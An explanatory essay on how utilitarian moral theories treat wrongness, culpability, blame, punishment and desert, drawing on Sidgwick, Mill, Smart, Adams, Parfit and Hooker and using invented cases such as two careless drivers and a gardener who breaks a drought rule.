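# Utilitarianism on blame, punishment and desert

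## Wrongness, blame and desert: the terms and the utilitarian starting point

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that acts, rules and institutions are good or bad according to their effects on well-being, or how well people's lives go. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed its classic versions in the late eighteenth and the nineteenth centuries. Utilitarians judge responses to wrongdoing the same way. They think that whether anyone should reproach a friend, fine a motorist or imprison a murderer depends only on the effects of doing so. Many people object that a murderer should suffer because of the murder, whether or not the suffering helps anybody. This thought is the basis of retributivism, the theory that wrongdoers deserve punishment and that this is a reason to punish them.

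Suppose a driver looks down to read a message on her phone, runs a red light and hits a man on the crossing, breaking his leg. She didn't mean to hurt anyone. Was her act wrong? Is she culpable? Should anybody blame her? Does she deserve to suffer for it? A utilitarian may answer yes to some of these questions and no to others, though people often treat them as a single question of "fault".

These questions are separate from whether she caused the injury and who should pay the hospital bill. She did cause it, but a falling branch can also cause an injury, and nobody thinks the branch did wrong. In *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, Caruso and Pereboom deny that anyone ever deserves to suffer in the retributivist sense, yet they accept that an injured person can sue a driver for damages. The claim for compensation rests on the victim's rights and on the driver's negligence having caused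 the loss.

### Wrong acts and culpable people

Whether the driver acted wrongly depends on what makes any act wrong. Consequentialists hold that right and wrong depend only on how good the outcomes are. This leaves open what makes an outcome good, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* notes that the bare definition covers even the theory that right acts are those that increase the number of goats in Texas. Utilitarians judge outcomes by well-being. Skelton's *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development* quotes Sidgwick's formula that right conduct "will produce the greatest amount of happiness on the whole", counting everyone whose happiness it affects.

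Act utilitarians apply this test to each act separately, and count an act as right if no available alternative would produce more total well-being. The driver could have left the phone alone, and that would have been better for everyone, so she acted wrongly. Rule utilitarians ask which rules would produce the most well-being if people generally accepted them, and count an act as right if those rules allow it. They reach the same verdict here. But if the junction had been empty and the message urgent, an act utilitarian who looks only at what actually happened may have to say that reading it was right. A rule utilitarian can still call it wrong, because a rule that let drivers read messages whenever they thought it safe would lead to many serious injuries.

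Whether an act is wrong and whether the person who did it is culpable are separate questions. A person is culpable, or blameworthy, for an act if they are a fitting target of blame for it, given what they knew, intended and could control. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, reasonably expecting it to help, and the teenager dies when the bus has a freak accident. If actual consequences determine whether an act is wrong, Alice acted wrongly. Some utilitarians accept this but add that she is not to blame, since her motives were good and she could not have foreseen the crash.

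Bob, in the same encyclopedia entry, is closer to the driver. He feeds his children a hamburger without noticing the rot on it, and they fall ill. He did not foresee this, but he easily could have if he had been paying attention. A utilitarian who counts only foreseen consequences has to say that Bob did nothing wrong, while one who counts foreseeable consequences says that he did. The driver, likewise, is ordinarily considered culpable because of what she could have known and done. She understood that reading at the wheel is dangerous, and nothing stopped her from waiting. If a first, unforeseeable seizure had caused the same collision, she would have had an excuse.

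### What blame is and what it costs

Philosophers disagree about what blame is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) describes several families of theory. On one, blame is a judgement about the wrongdoer, which Michael Zimmerman compares to entering a "debit" in a moral ledger. On another, it is an emotion, and R. Jay Wallace names resentment, indignation and, towards oneself, guilt. A counterexample to the first is a criminal who correctly judges a partner's crime wicked and admires the partner for it, which hardly looks like blame. A counterexample to the second is that people seem able to blame Nero for the burning of Rome without feeling much about him. In everyday use, the word covers the judgement, the emotion and open reproach, and a utilitarian has a practical reason to distinguish them because they have different effects. The driver loses nothing if the pedestrian's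 sister privately concludes that the driver was at fault and never acts on it, but may suffer if she says so in front of the driver's colleagues.

*Basically Deserved Blame and Its Value* (McKenna 2019) discusses open blame, directed at a person who can recognise it. It identifies three harms to the wrongdoer. People withdraw from her or treat her differently, so she loses some of her ordinary social life. They demand an apology or an explanation, which limits her freedom to live as she wishes. She also finds all this emotionally taxing. McKenna thinks anyone who defends blaming must therefore defend these harms too. He is not a utilitarian about desert, so utilitarians and non-utilitarians can agree on this point.

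McKenna thinks the harms of punishment have no upper limit comparable to that of blame, since they include confinement, fines and physical injury. He also thinks that a punisher must intend to harm, whereas a blamer may only want an answer, knowing that the reproach will hurt. Some philosophers reject such a sharp distinction and treat blame as informal punishment. The distinction matters less to an act utilitarian than to most people, since the wrongdoer's distress counts the same whether someone intended it or only foresaw it. An act utilitarian considers how large the harm is, how long it lasts and what it achieves.

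### Deserving blame and being worth blaming

A claim about desert has three parts: a person, what they deserve, and the basis on which they deserve it. For example, a driver deserves reproach because she drove carelessly. Desert is basic if it needs no further justification. The driver would then deserve reproach just because of what she did, whatever good or harm reproaching her would do. "Basic desert" is philosophers' jargon, but Menges thinks the idea is familiar from daily life, as when we say that neighbours deserve blame for keeping us awake all night. McKenna, who defends basic desert, holds that it gives a reason for blaming that other considerations can outweigh, so it does not follow that anyone ought to blame the neighbours.

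A utilitarian could keep the word "desert" but change its meaning. Sidgwick described a "utilitarian interpretation" on which saying that someone deserves a reward means that rewarding them is expedient, because it will encourage similar services. He may have meant only that a determinist would have to say this. Extended to penalties, the interpretation makes deserving punishment the same as being usefully punished, and the two plainly differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the case of a very popular man who has done something bad, though no one believes he is guilty. Punishing him would enrage his admirers, who would think someone had framed him, so it may bring no benefit even though he is guilty.

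Whether it is useful to blame someone is likewise a separate question from whether they are blameworthy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* observes that a utilitarian would do better to flatter and cajole people who take criticism badly. Such people may still be entirely blameworthy. Conversely, a sharp word may stop a two-year-old from running into the road, though a child of that age is not culpable for anything.

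The difference is clearer if we compare two versions of the driver. In one, she is horrified, visits the man in hospital and keeps her phone in the boot of the car from then on. In the other, she complains that he should have looked where he was going. She is equally culpable for the collision in both versions, because nothing that happens afterwards can change what she knew and could control at the time. But a reproach might do the defiant driver some good, while it would mostly make the horrified one more miserable. How useful blame is also depends on who else hears it, which has no bearing on her culpability.

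The utilitarian therefore needs two separate judgements, one about whether the driver is blameworthy and one about whether to blame her. Effects bear directly on the second, but it is less clear whether a utilitarian can make good sense of the first. The Internet Encyclopedia objects that, on the utilitarian account, people seem to deserve criticism only in the way a cracked mug does. It is useful for everyone to know about the crack, but the mug is hardly blameworthy. The comparison is a little unfair, since criticism may change how the driver drives but cannot change the mug. Even so, the fact that criticism can influence her does not obviously mean she is at fault.

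### Consequentialists who count desert

Consequentialism is compatible with basic desert. A consequentialist can hold that we should produce the best outcomes and that an outcome is better, other things equal, when wrongdoers get the suffering they deserve.

G. E. Moore took a position of this sort. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he considers a whole made up of two evils, wickedness and pain. He sees no reason to think such a whole is ever good, but he holds that it may be less bad than the wickedness alone, "quite apart from consequences". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* sets out the arithmetic. The value of a whole is the value of its parts plus whatever value their combination has. Suppose the wickedness is worth −10, the pain −4, and their combination in one life +6. The total is −8, which is better than −10, even though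 the pain is still bad and has helped nobody.

Later writers, among them Fred Feldman and Shelly Kagan, have built desert into the theory of value in more detail. In one simple formula from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on desert, each person's contribution to the value of the world is their level of well-being minus the distance between that level and the level they deserve. Suppose the driver's well-being is 50 and her carelessness means that she deserves only 40. She contributes 50 − 10 = 40. If she loses 10 units of well-being, she contributes 40 − 0 = 40, so her loss leaves the value of the world unchanged. If the formula counted the mismatch double, the same loss would raise her contribution from 30 to 40, and hurting her would make the world better.

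Pure utilitarians count it as a loss of 10 in either case. They hold that only well-being has value in itself, so desert has none, and that each person's well-being counts equally. Moore is a consequentialist, but he thinks deserved suffering is good in itself, and no one who thinks that is a pure utilitarian. The dispute over blame and punishment is sharpest with the pure view, because a pure utilitarian can justify making the driver worse off only by some benefit elsewhere.

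### The argument in steps

The pure utilitarian's reasoning goes as follows.

1. Only well-being has value in itself, and each person's well-being counts equally.
2. Blame and punishment usually lower the well-being of the people who receive them.
3. Doing something that lowers a person's well-being needs a justification.
4. Only effects on well-being can supply that justification.
5. So past guilt is never in itself a reason to make someone suffer. It matters only as evidence about later effects, or as a cause of them.

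Premise 2 is an empirical claim that few people would dispute; Bentham simply called punishment an evil. Premise 4 is a more substantial assumption than it may seem, because it does not follow from premise 1. Someone could think that only well-being is valuable and still believe in duties that have nothing to do with promoting it. Getting from premise 1 to premise 4 requires consequentialism.

Guilt still has plenty of practical importance on this view. The driver read a message in traffic, which is some evidence that she will do it again. Her act also has continuing effects. The injured man is angry and afraid because of it, and other drivers who hear of her fine may leave their own phones alone. The pure utilitarian denies that any reason to hurt her would remain without this evidence and these effects.

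Retributivists believe that one would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014, revised November 2026) attributes to them the view that it is "morally right or intrinsically good" for a legitimate punisher to impose deserved punishment. Either claim can be used to resist the argument, and those who think deserved suffering is good in itself reject premise 1. McKenna argues similarly about blame. He compares a world in which someone makes a hurtful racist remark and suffers nothing for it with a world in which other people's blame leaves the speaker modestly worse off. He thinks the second world is better because the speaker deserves to be worse off. If we assume that the blame benefits no one, a pure utilitarian must prefer the first world, and McKenna concedes that some readers will.

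Other defenders of desert make no claim about which world is better. Joel Feinberg held that people ought to get what they deserve unless a stronger consideration counts against it. T. M. Scanlon thinks that wrongdoing can make it appropriate to withdraw goodwill from the wrongdoer, but denies that this involves thinking it good that the wrongdoer's life goes worse. Someone who argues like this about punishment can reject premise 4 without disputing premise 1, on the ground that a harsh response can be justified by what a person did and not only by what the response will achieve. McKenna finds this unsatisfying if desert only makes blame permissible, because permission to hurt someone is not a reason to do it.

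A critic of the reasoning itself also rejects premise 4, at least where it concerns blame. Retributivists object to the word "only", whereas this critic doubts that good effects are the right sort of reason for blame at all. The best-known source of this objection is P. F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). Suppose the injured man learns that his resentment will make the roads safer. That is worth knowing, but it has no bearing on whether the driver treated his safety as unimportant, which is what he resents.

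## Act utilitarianism: blaming is a separate act with its own effects

For an act utilitarian, reproaching a careless driver is also an act and has to pass the same test as her driving. The reproach may fail that test even though she acted wrongly, and it may sometimes be right to reproach people who did the best thing they could.

### Praising a wrong act

In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick works this out mostly for praise. He thinks that, strictly speaking, a utilitarian has no room for conduct that goes beyond duty, because it is always wrong to knowingly do anything other than what one believes will most promote general happiness. But people naturally compare each other with an average standard and admire whoever rises above it. Sidgwick wants utilitarians to encourage this, because people need praise as well as blame to do as well as they can. He concludes that it is reasonable to praise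 any conduct that tends to produce more happiness than an average person's would have in the same circumstances. This average varies with the period and the country, and he thinks utilitarians should keep trying to raise it.

Suppose a woman gives away a tenth of her salary when giving a fifth would do the most good. If she knows this, she acts wrongly by Sidgwick's strict standard. But most people in her position give far less, so he would praise her.

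Sidgwick is more cautious about blame because he counts the pain of remorse and of other people's disapproval against it. He thinks utilitarians should not use disapproval to enforce a rule where doing so would add little or doubtful happiness, though they can still praise people who do well in that part of life. He also thinks one can consistently admire a disposition while disapproving of what it led someone to do on a particular occasion.

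Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, gives the best-known example of this. In 1938, a man saves someone from drowning in a river near Berchtesgaden, and the person he saves is Adolf Hitler. With time to think, an act utilitarian who noticed the forelock and moustache would have estimated the probability that this was Hitler and, if it was high enough, left him to drown. The rescuer has no time, so he trusts his instincts, and Smart defends this habit because it usually leads people to do what an act utilitarian would recommend. Saving Hitler was still wrong, but Smart thinks an act utilitarian who knew who was in the water should praise the rescuer, because praise strengthens a courageous and benevolent disposition that may lead him to save Winston Churchill next time.

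The rescuer's ignorance matters only indirectly. If he had recognised Hitler and saved him out of admiration, praising him would have encouraged a harmful disposition, and Smart's reason for praising him would no longer apply.

Smart also describes the reverse, a right act that others should condemn. He imagines promising a friend who is dying on a desert island that the friend's fortune will go to a jockey club. After his own rescue, he decides that a hospital would do more good with the money. Nobody else knows of the promise, so breaking it will not weaken anyone's faith in promises. Smart admits that he would probably keep his word out of habit, but he thinks it would be most rational to give the money to the hospital. He also thinks that if a note in a bottle later revealed the promise, it would be most rational for other people to condemn him. He doesn't say why, but presumably letting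 him off would weaken the faith in promises that secrecy had protected.

Utilitarians can praise the rescuer without saying anything they do not believe. Smart suggests reserving "right" for the most rational thing to do and using "good" to praise the motive, so an onlooker can truthfully call the rescue a wrong act from a good motive. It is harder to condemn the promise-breaker honestly, because his motive was benevolent and his act was right by the condemner's own standard. An honest condemner could say that a readiness to break secret promises is dangerous in most people, but this is much milder than what people usually mean by condemning someone.

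### Free will and the lazy schoolboy

Many people think that blame makes sense only if the wrongdoer had free will. In *Free-Will, Praise and Blame*, Smart (1961) attacks the libertarian account of free will and asks how our attitudes should change once we give it up. On this account, which is unrelated to political libertarianism, some human choices are free because earlier events do not determine them, and these choices are not mere chance either.

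Smart argues that nothing could fit this description. He takes determinism to mean that a superhuman calculator, knowing the laws of nature and the state of a wide enough region of the universe at one time, could in principle predict every event there at a later time. An event happens by pure chance if even this calculator couldn't predict it, however much it knew about the past. Every event is either predictable in this way or not, so there is no third possibility for a free choice. A choice determined by earlier events isn't free in the libertarian's sense, and one that happens by pure chance seems no more under the person's control than a twitch.

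Smart's main opponent was C. A. Campbell, who believed in a "contra-causal freedom" that people exercise only when they act from duty against their strongest desire. Since duty and desire seldom conflict, Campbell could explain why people are mostly predictable. In *Ethics, Persuasion and Truth*, Smart (1984) replies that the sense of duty is one more desire, instilled by upbringing, and that we call a desire the strongest because it is the one we act on. Campbell also appealed to introspection, since both courses seem really open to a person torn between duty and temptation. Smart answers that what "could" happen depends on which conditions we hold fixed, and talk of this kind is compatible with determinism. If he drops a china plate and it survives, he can say that it could have broken, meaning that it would have if it had fallen slightly differently, whereas an aluminium plate could not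 have broken however he dropped it.

A libertarian can accept Smart's definitions and still resist the conclusion. If no calculator could predict a choice, then the past does not fix it, but it takes a further argument to show that the person making the choice doesn't control it. Calling the choice "pure chance" may only hide the need for that argument. Still, it is hard to say what this control would consist in, and Smart thought that Campbell had not explained it.

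Smart justifies holding people responsible with the example of two schoolboys who have neglected their homework, one stupid and the other lazy. *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited* (Jefferson 2019) quotes the passage. Tommy, the stupid boy, is too stupid for threats, promises and punishments to make a difference, but the lazy boy responds to them. The lazy boy's environment may wholly determine whether he does his homework, but the threatening schoolmaster is part of that environment. Treating him as responsible therefore has what Smart calls a "clear pragmatic justification", even if determinism is true.

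Smart thinks that praise and blame, as people ordinarily practise them, are not simply opposites. Praise is often a kind of grading. When we praise an apple or a footballer's skill, we tell others what the apple or the footballer is like. The opposite of praise in this sense is "dispraise", and a schoolmaster can dispraise a pupil's arithmetic without holding it against him. Smart thinks ordinary blame adds the idea that the person deserves it, which he traces to the belief in libertarian free will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar contrast in everyday speech, where we praise buildings and loyal pets but could not blame them, however much they disappointed us.

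Smart recommends that we grade people's moral qualities as readily as their other qualities, but stop judging people in the sense that implies desert. He would also have us stop reproaching ourselves, unless the reproach amounts to resolving to do better next time. He thinks judging people by desert has done harm. His example is a rich man in nineteenth-century England who sees his unsuccessful rivals starving and tells himself it is their own fault because they had the same opportunities as he did.

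This is consistent with Smart's earlier advice to condemn the promise-breaker if one can condemn people for the effects of doing so, without believing that they deserve it. However, his argument against desert needs the premise that nobody can deserve blame without libertarian freedom, and his attack on that freedom doesn't establish this premise. Someone who thinks that people can deserve blame for acts determined by earlier events could agree with everything he says about Campbell.

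One problem with the schoolboy test is that rewards and punishments also influence dogs. Jefferson reports that critics complain Smart's account leaves little difference between holding people responsible and training them. Later defenders have revised the account partly for this reason.

### When blame is worth its cost

Ruth and Owen have each run a red light while reading a message and broken someone's leg. They were equally careless, and each has a 12 per cent chance of causing another collision, which would cost 100 units of well-being. A sharp reproach costs 5 units, mostly in distress to the person who receives it. Ruth takes criticism to heart, and a reproach would lower her chance of another collision to 3 per cent. Owen understands criticism perfectly well but shrugs it off, and his chance would fall only to 10.5 per cent. (All the numbers are invented.)

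Reproaching Ruth prevents an expected (0.12 − 0.03) × 100 = 9 units of harm, for a net gain of 4. Reproaching Owen prevents (0.12 − 0.105) × 100 = 1.5 units, for a net loss of 3.5. If the only alternative is silence, an act utilitarian should reproach Ruth but not Owen.

There are usually alternatives besides silence, and a reproach with a net gain is still wrong if one of them would do better. Suppose a quiet conversation with Ruth would do 1 unit of harm and prevent 8. Its net gain is 7, so the sharp reproach is wrong even though it is better than silence. Effects on onlookers can also change the result. If hearing Owen criticised would make other drivers take more care, preventing a further 4 units of harm, the total benefit rises to 5.5 and reproaching him becomes barely worthwhile.

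As with the horrified and the defiant driver, none of this affects culpability, and Owen is as culpable as Ruth. That leaves open what culpability does depend on, if not on whether blame would work.

An act utilitarian could deny that culpability is independent of the effects of blame and extend Smart's treatment of the schoolboys to the drivers. Owen would then be less responsible than Ruth because he is harder to influence. This is hard to believe, because people could then reduce their responsibility for harming others by learning to ignore criticism. And if effects on onlookers count, Owen could become culpable because a crowd had gathered, though nothing about him or his driving had changed.

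A better option is Frank Jackson's account of blameworthiness, which Smart discusses in his 1984 book. Jackson holds that people are blameworthy for failing to maximise "expected moral utility". For a utilitarian this is an act's expected utility, found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by how probable the agent thinks it is, then adding up the results. People with other moral views may also give value to other things, such as keeping a moral rule. Negligent people may never have thought about the risks, but they are blameworthy for failing to think, since stopping to think also has expected utility. On this account Ruth and Owen are equally blameworthy, because each took a serious risk for the sake of a message that could wait.

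Asking whether blame is useful often gives the same verdict as Jackson's test, though not for Ruth and Owen, and this frequent agreement may be why people confuse the two. Smart compares a man who hands a charity's money to an armed robber with a secret agent who, also at gunpoint, reveals the names of colleagues whom the enemy will then kill. He thinks both men act freely, since each does what he most wants in the circumstances, but we blame only the agent. Smart's explanation is that blaming the agent is useful because it may encourage other agents to hold out, while nobody gains if people carrying charity money learn to die rather than hand it over. Jackson's test gives the same verdicts, because the expected harm of losing the money is smaller than that of losing a life, and the expected harm of giving up the names is greater.

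Jackson's test lets an act utilitarian say that Owen is just as culpable as Ruth. But calling him blameworthy then only grades his conduct. It doesn't give anyone a reason to reproach him, as culpability usually does. Many people would think it unfair to reproach Ruth and spare Owen when they did the same thing. For an act utilitarian, this unfairness matters only if someone notices it, for example if Ruth finds out and minds, or if other people become cynical about being blamed.

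### Wrong acts from good motives

Unlike Hitler's rescuer, Clare, a mother in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), knows what she is doing. She can either give her child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one, and she helps her child out of love. If the right act is the one with the best outcome, she acts wrongly. But parents who love their children generally do far more good than parents without that love could, so it would be wrong for Clare to rid herself of the love that leads her to act wrongly here. Parfit calls this blameless wrongdoing.

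Parfit considers Clare blameless because she acted from a motive that she ought to keep, and this explanation holds whether or not reproaching her would be useful. An act utilitarian might instead answer that blame would weaken her love or make her miserable, and so do more harm than good. That may be true, but it makes her blamelessness depend on how blame affects her. If a gentle reproach would lead Clare to help the stranger next time and would leave her love intact, an act utilitarian should reproach her. Parfit's sense of "blameless" is therefore closer to "not culpable" than to "not useful to blame".

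In *Motive Utilitarianism* (1976), Robert Adams had already described how a good motive can lead to wrong acts. The title refers to the theory that one pattern of motivation is morally better than another to the extent that it has more utility. His example has lower stakes than Parfit's. Jack, an art lover visiting the cathedral at Chartres for the first time, is so absorbed that he stays all day, looking even at the carvings on the choir screen that he doesn't much enjoy. As a result, he will miss his dinner, drive for hours at night, which he hates, and have trouble finding a bed. He knows that he would be happier on balance if he skipped the carvings, but he wants to see everything.

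A motive can be right even when the act it leads to is wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an absorbed Jack gets 50 units of enjoyment from the cathedral and loses 8 by leaving late, for a total of 42. If he had left earlier, he would have lost only 2, for a total of 48, so staying was wrong. But if he had cared enough about maximising utility to leave on time, he would have enjoyed the cathedral much less, and his total might have been 30. His actual motives are therefore better than the ones that would have made him leave on time.

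Suppose that Jack was once painfully conscientious and took "capriciousness training" to become more relaxed. Adams argues that Jack's lingering at the screen is still a new choice, and we can ask whether it is right. An act utilitarian might object that the lingering is an inescapable part of the earlier right act of taking the training, in the way that hitting the ground is part of jumping from a burning building. Adams replies that Jack, unlike someone who has jumped, can change course, because he can walk away from the screen whenever he wants to.

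Adams argues that anyone who holds both theories has to say that it is often morally better not even to try to do what one ought to do. He doubts that obligations people should take this lightly are moral obligations at all. His preferred solution is "conscience utilitarianism", on which we have a duty to do something if and only if the most useful kind of conscience we could have would demand it. A conscience that troubled us over every small loss of utility would spoil too many innocent pleasures, so on this view Jack does nothing wrong. The most useful conscience would still forbid shoplifting from a cheap store, even when the theft does only slight harm.

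It's less clear how Clare would judge her act if she had such a conscience, since the stranger loses a great deal. Adams discusses a somewhat similar person, who can't bring themselves to sacrifice a friend's happiness when an important duty requires it. He isn't sure it could ever be best to be like this. If it could, he thinks the person should seriously feel guilty for failing in the duty, and that doing the duty would have taken a motive to be ashamed of. Adams therefore leaves room for guilt whichever way the person acts, while Parfit finds no blame.

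Adams also doubts that utility is all that matters in a motive. A general's bloodthirstiness may on some occasion have better effects than kindness would, perhaps even predictably, but we still want to call it the worse motive. Judging motives by their average effects instead of their effects on each occasion is difficult, because the same desire might count as a desire to protect one's spouse or as a desire to protect a corrupt head of government, and the averages for these would be very different.

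### Resentment that nobody chooses

People choose whether to reproach someone, but the pedestrian with the broken leg didn't choose to resent the driver and can't stop at will. Act utilitarianism ranks the acts open to a person, so it doesn't directly apply to his resentment.

Act utilitarians can judge what he does about the feeling. He can go over the accident every night, or he can see a friend who will calm him down. Suppose he loses 2 units of well-being a week because resentment keeps him awake, and the resentment does nobody any good once he has made his complaint. If spending a few evenings with the friend would lower his well-being by 3 units but end the resentment five weeks sooner, he would avoid losing 10 units and ought to go. This settles how he should manage his resentment, but we may also want to know whether it is right for him to feel it.

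Adams similarly distinguishes the motives a person should try to have from the motives they should have. In another of his examples, Martha is an overscrupulous utilitarian who realises that she and the people around her would be happier if she took a keen interest in particular things for their own sake. She has tried everything to develop such interests and failed, while Mary has always had them. Martha has acted as well as she could, so an act utilitarian can find nothing to criticise, but a motive utilitarian can say that she has lived less well than Mary because her motives were less useful.

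A utilitarian could extend this test from desires to resentment, and call the pedestrian's resentment good to the extent that having it is useful. Resentment that shows may make other people more careful, and it may give him the determination to complain. If he keeps it to himself and does nothing about it, it mostly affects him, and its effects are mostly unpleasant. Private resentment would then nearly always be bad unless he learned something from it, such as whom not to trust. This is a strange result for someone who silently resents a serious betrayal, because many people would think the resentment is appropriate, even if they felt sorry for the person living with it.

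Self-blame raises the same issue. In his half of the debate in *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams 1973), Bernard Williams claims that utilitarians are not keen on self-blame because they think it unproductive. He infers that once the time for deciding has passed, they have no use for asking whether they did the right thing. Adams is not persuaded, because self-blame may improve a person's later conduct and anyone who wants to act well will naturally want to have acted well. But he defends the usefulness of self-blame only in general, and a person's guilt may last long after it has stopped being useful.

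### When one person makes no difference

Separating acts from blame may also help consequentialists with a different problem. In his 1956 paper, Smart imagines a drought in which the authorities forbid people to water their gardens. One man reasons that nearly everyone will obey, that the water he uses is negligible, and that his flowers will make people happy, so he waters them in secret. If his reasoning is sound, act utilitarianism implies that he acts rightly. Smart accepts that such a right act "may be rationally condemned", and thinks that others should condemn the gardener if they find out.

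Schmidt (2025), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Blame*, develops a general answer along these lines. Becoming vegan, cutting one's emissions and voting all seem to have the structure of Smart's drought, in that the outcome is better if enough people cooperate, but what any one person does seems to change nothing. Consequentialists have mostly responded by re-examining whether the individual's act is right or wrong. Baum (2025), in *Doing Wrong with Others*, for example, proposes replacing the usual test of single acts with a consequentialism for groups of agents. Schmidt thinks consequentialists should also ask when to praise and blame people. There may be good consequentialist reasons to praise a person's veganism even if it does not change the overall outcome, because praise and blame influence whether people cooperate. This would also explain why vegans seem to merit some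 credit and people who refuse to cooperate some criticism.

Other consequentialists argue that a single person can make a difference. Suppose a buyer who gives up chicken has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a supplier to order 1,000 fewer birds. The expected reduction is 1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1 bird, the same as if each purchase had its own small effect. If this is how markets work, giving up chicken is right for ordinary act-utilitarian reasons. Schmidt's approach has more to add when one person has no chance of making a difference, as when the reservoir is so far from running dry that watering one garden can't matter.

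But then it isn't obvious why a single reproach should matter. Suppose the town has 1,000 households, 20 of them break the rule, and the water fails only if more than 100 do. If a neighbour shames one gardener into stopping, 19 households still break the rule and the water supply is no safer. If the reproach does 5 units of harm and prevents none, it is wrong by the same test that made the watering right. Schmidt can reply that blame often reaches more people than the act it responds to. A public scolding might discourage dozens of households, this year and in later droughts, so it is more likely than one household's watering to affect whether the total ever passes 100.

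How much good blame does depends on the case. Schmidt draws on recent instrumentalist theories of responsibility. Jefferson explains that several of these justify the general practice of holding people responsible by its overall effects, without requiring every instance of blame to do good. A town in which neighbours criticise each other for wasting water may well get through droughts better than one in which they don't. But an act utilitarian must also assess each reproach separately, because a useful practice can include many reproaches that only hurt someone, and by the act-utilitarian test each of those is wrong.

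## Rule utilitarianism: choosing the rules of blame by their results

Rule utilitarians judge blame as a general practice instead of judging each reproach separately. One source of this idea is chapter 5 of *Utilitarianism*, where John Stuart Mill writes that we do not call an act wrong unless we mean that the person "ought to be punished in some way or other for doing it". For Mill, punishment can include other people's disapproval when the law should not intervene, and the person's own conscience when other people should not intervene either. He compares a duty to a debt, which others may demand from us even if they sometimes have good reasons not to. We may admire people who do more than their duty, but we don't think anyone should be punished for not doing more.

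There are two ways to read this. On the first, an act is wrong because someone ought to impose a penalty for it, even if only the person who did it. On the second, an act is wrong for some other reason, such as having worse effects than an alternative, and people who call it wrong usually also want some penalty for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* gives some evidence for the second reading. Early in *Utilitarianism* Mill says that actions are right "in proportion as they tend to promote happiness", and in a letter to John Venn he says that an act's moral status depends on its own consequences. But in chapter 5 he uses punishment to distinguish duty from mere expediency. Punishment could not mark that distinction if every act with less than the best effects were already wrong.

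The encyclopedia calls the first reading "sanction utilitarianism". Mill thinks that whether we ought to penalise an act depends on whether doing so is useful. If an act is wrong only when we ought to penalise it, then whether it is wrong depends on this too. This leaves room for conduct beyond duty. The woman who gives away a tenth of her salary could do more good by giving a fifth, but if neither criticism nor guilt would do any good, she does nothing wrong. An act utilitarian can also decline to blame her, while still calling her act wrong, so the encyclopedia questions whether sanction utilitarianism has a real advantage here.

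It also has an awkward result for Ruth and Owen, the two equally careless drivers. Reproaching Ruth did more good than harm, but reproaching Owen, who shrugs off criticism, did not. If no other penalty, including a guilty conscience, would do any good with Owen, then it was not wrong for him to read a message at the wheel, though it was wrong for Ruth.

The encyclopedia also objects that penalising someone is itself an act, so we can ask whether it is right. If the answer depends on whether we should penalise people who fail to impose the penalty, we must ask the same about that second penalty, and so on without end. Sanction utilitarians stop the regress by saying that imposing a penalty is right if it has the best effects. But then they judge penalties by one standard and all other acts by another. A defender could reply that "ought" in "ought to be punished" means only that punishment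 would be expedient, and that Mill had just distinguished expediency from duty. This reply makes the theory consistent but doesn't address the case of Ruth and Owen.

The problem with Ruth and Owen arises because we test penalties one person at a time. If we ask instead which kinds of act people should generally feel guilty about and criticise in each other, both drivers fall under the same rule. In *Mill's Moral Standard*, Eggleston (2017) considers a rule-utilitarian interpretation of Mill alongside the act and sanction interpretations. Whatever Mill intended, later philosophers developed the rule version in much more detail.

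### Choosing a moral code

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* lists Richard Brandt among the most prominent rule consequentialists. For Brandt, a moral code consists of motives and feelings as well as rules. People who accept a rule against lying are reluctant to lie, feel guilty if they do, and disapprove of others who do. In his view, an act is wrong if the best code for the agent's society would forbid it, and the same code determines which excuses count and how blameworthy the agent is.

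Brad Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) proposes a similar test, on which rules are justified if the expected value of their general internalisation is at least as great as that of any alternative. "Value" leaves open whether anything matters besides well-being. Internalising a rule means having it shape one's motives and dispositions, not just memorising it. We therefore have to count all the effects of people coming to care about a rule, not only the effects of their following it. For example, a rule against taking a special interest in one's own children would distress many parents even before they did anything to comply with it.

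Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, explains why some moral codes are hard to teach. Long and complicated codes are hard to learn and remember correctly. Demanding ones are hard to care about, because people naturally care more about themselves and their friends than about strangers. Sidgwick had already recognised many of these difficulties. He describes common morality as a kind of unwritten legislation enforced by "social disfavour and contempt", and warns that a rule that would do more good if established may be too subtle for most people to adopt, or require more self-control than they have.

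Hooker thinks the code that would pass the test is close to ordinary morality. It forbids attacking people, stealing, breaking promises and lying. It requires people to take special responsibility for their children and friends, to do good for others in general, and to prevent disasters even if this means breaking one of the other rules. Neither of these last two duties requires more than a significant sacrifice over a whole life. Hooker leaves "significant" vague on purpose because he thinks any precise limit would be too inflexible.

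Rule utilitarianism limits how much people must give because a more demanding rule can do less good overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule requiring people to give away a tenth of their income would bring strangers 100 units of well-being, but that the giving, the teaching, and the guilt and criticism of those who fell short would take away 40. A rule requiring a fifth would bring 150 units but take away 110, because more people would resist it and more would feel guilty for breaking it. The first rule has a net gain of 60 and the second 40, so the woman who gives a tenth does her duty, though another tenth from her might do more good than harm. By contrast, as Quinton (1973) notes in *Utilitarian Ethics*, if only the best available act is right, then people nearly always act wrongly.

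The code also gives a stable standard of blameworthiness. Hooker holds that an act is blameworthy if and only if it is wrong and the agent has no excuse. In his example, a woman who throws a punch has an excuse because someone secretly drugged her. Ruth and Owen have no excuse, so they are equally blameworthy, even though Owen is indifferent to criticism.

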